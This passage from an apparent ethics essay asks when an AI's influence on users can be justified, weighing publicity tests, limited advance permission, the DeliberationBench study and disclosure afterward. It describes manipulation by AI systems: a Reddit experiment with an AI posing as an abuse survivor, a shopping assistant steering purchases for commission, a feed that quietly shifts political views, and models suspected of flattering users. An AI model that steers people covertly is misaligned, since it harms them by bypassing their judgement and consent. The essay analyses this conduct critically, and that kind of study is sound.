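Another test, which does not depend on the user's approval, is whether the influence could be defended publicly. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a version of this principle to governments, arguing that a government should not steer citizens in ways it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly.

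The Zurich experiment on Reddit fails a strict version of the test, because the researchers could hardly have continued after announcing that an AI would pose as a survivor of sexual violence. But they could have given a general warning, so the result depends on how detailed the announcement has to be. The operator of Ines's feed could easily announce that the feed ranks posts by expected engagement, but it couldn't have announced the tilt in her feed because nobody knew about it yet.

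"Could have announced" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the influence would still have worked, or that the company could have justified it. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, the persuasion still worked when a warning and labels disclosed it, but that doesn't make it fair to the shoppers.

The test is most useful for ruling influences out. A company can apply it before launch, without knowing anyone's later preferences. An instruction to hide sponsorship from customers fails at once. If an influence passes, however, the company could have announced it beforehand, so it has to explain why it didn't and has a weaker excuse for telling people only afterward.

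### General permission with a right to undo

Users can't approve every influence in advance, but they might approve a type of influence within limits. Dworkin describes a similar kind of advance consent, using the example of Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Adults who know they can be irrational might likewise agree to "social insurance policies" that let others restrict them in certain circumstances. Dworkin admits that such an agreement is close to a blank check and therefore needs careful limits.

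Two of those limits apply well to AI systems. The authorities must meet a heavy burden of proof that the interference prevents harm or does good, and they must use the least restrictive alternative, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. A company that wants to steer users toward healthier habits would need evidence that the steering works and that a simple reminder wouldn't be enough.

Other parts of the argument apply poorly to AI systems. Odysseus knew the danger, chose the remedy himself and gave the order to men who wanted him to survive. None of this is true of a user who accepts a company's terms of service. Dworkin is also discussing interference for a person's own good, while a shopping assistant may be steering the user for a commission, and few rational people would agree to that in advance.

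General permission should be easy to withdraw. Phipps-Morgan imagines a dieter who asks a friend to stop her from overeating at a feast but, once there, thinks it over and decides she no longer wants to diet. Phipps-Morgan argues that the friend should respect her present decision if she has made it autonomously. Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, likewise trusted people's judgment less when they made irrevocable decisions about their distant future.

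A workable permission might let Ines's assistant prefer partner shops for one year when products are comparable. It would forbid invented people and appeals to distress, and require the company to tell her within two days of any purchase over her budget. She could end it at any time. Facebook said users had agreed to its emotion experiment by accepting a data use policy, but the permission it claimed had none of this detail.

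The right to undo is harder to provide. The company could delete a stored memory or reset a profile in seconds, and a shop could take back a bicycle, but no company can give Ines back the opinion she held 18 months ago. It can only give her accurate information and opposing arguments and stop influencing her, which may not be enough to reverse the change. General permission is therefore easier to defend for purchases than for political views.

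### Comparing AI influence with citizens' deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls, rather than asking the influenced person to judge it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the policy questions again. People who disagree about policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

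The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. In it, 4,088 Americans gave their views before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed the policies, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

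Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). There was no such association among people who had talked about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

The models did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chatbot conversations it was essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

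The comparison is valuable because users' approval can't distort it. People rated the models quite differently, but the models' effects on opinion were very similar. This is another reason not to rely on how much users liked a conversation. However, opinions moving in the same direction doesn't show that the process was fair, because a story about an invented baker could push people the same way as a careful discussion of traffic data. Hewitt and colleagues say that the mechanisms may differ, and they don't want developers to train models toward the benchmark.

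They also acknowledge that somebody has to choose the experts' material, that all the data come from the United States, and that old polls go out of date. A model might also give people better information than the poll did, so people should investigate a mismatch before faulting the model. Because the results are averages, Ines could learn from them whether her chatbot tends to shift people's opinions as an informed discussion would, but not whether it had treated her fairly.

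### What disclosure can do without legitimating anything

Telling people afterward is worthwhile even if it never makes a wrong permissible. It can deter companies, although perhaps less than one might hope. In Ines's invented log, the company earned €54 from her purchase. Suppose each returned bicycle costs the company that commission plus €100. If disclosure led one buyer in seven to return the bicycle, roughly the share of keepers who gave up their book in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the company would still earn about €32 per sale. It would lose money only if more than 35% of buyers returned theirs, so any further deterrence would have to come from fines or lost customers.

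Disclosure also supports complaints and compensation. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for damage that a platform caused by breaking the law. A user has to know about an influence before she can bring such a claim, and she would still have to prove the breach and the damage. Disclosure can therefore help users who don't approve of what it reveals, and it may help the angriest users most.

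People can also use what they learn to correct false beliefs, whether or not they forgive the company. They can then decide what to accept from then on, as hospital patients can under deferred consent. Once Ines knows how her feed works, she can decide whether to keep it. If she does, her informed permission covers the coming months much better than her original click on the terms of service. Companies would have to ask again when the system changed significantly, and they couldn't treat her silence as a yes.

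### What each position would require

| Position | When it would accept disclosure afterward | Does reversibility matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunderson and Van De Veer: consent comes first | As information, an apology or grounds for a claim, but never as permission for the past | It limits the harm but can't supply permission |
| Carter: later consent can justify | The person agrees once informed, and the influence did not cause her agreement | Not essential, but undoing the influence helps to test what caused her agreement |
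| Chwang: consent means not minding | She gives up any claim, by a route that uses her own reasoning | Not essential |
| Deferred consent | Nobody could ask in time, a committee approved the plan, and she can now stop | The past treatment may be irreversible, but she must be able to end her participation |
| Christman's test | Knowing the history, she would not have resisted | Not essential, but she must still be able to reflect freely |
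| Publicity | The company could have announced and defended the influence beforehand | Not essential |
| General permission | She agreed to the type of influence and its limits, and hears in time to act | Essential |
| Comparison with deliberation | As a supplement to evidence that the system moves people as fair discussion would | Not essential |

The bicycle purchase comes closest to satisfying most of these positions. If Ines had agreed in advance to a limited preference for partner shops, and had been told about it within the 14-day return period, even Gunderson would have little to object to, since Ines would have given permission first. The disclosure would let her check that the company had kept to what she agreed to.

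Her opinion of the driving charge is a much harder case. She gave no specific permission, the influence may have shaped the standards she now judges it by, and nobody can restore her earlier view. If she had voted in a city referendum on the charge before learning about the tilt in her feed, she could still change her mind, demand an explanation or leave the platform, but she couldn't take back her vote.
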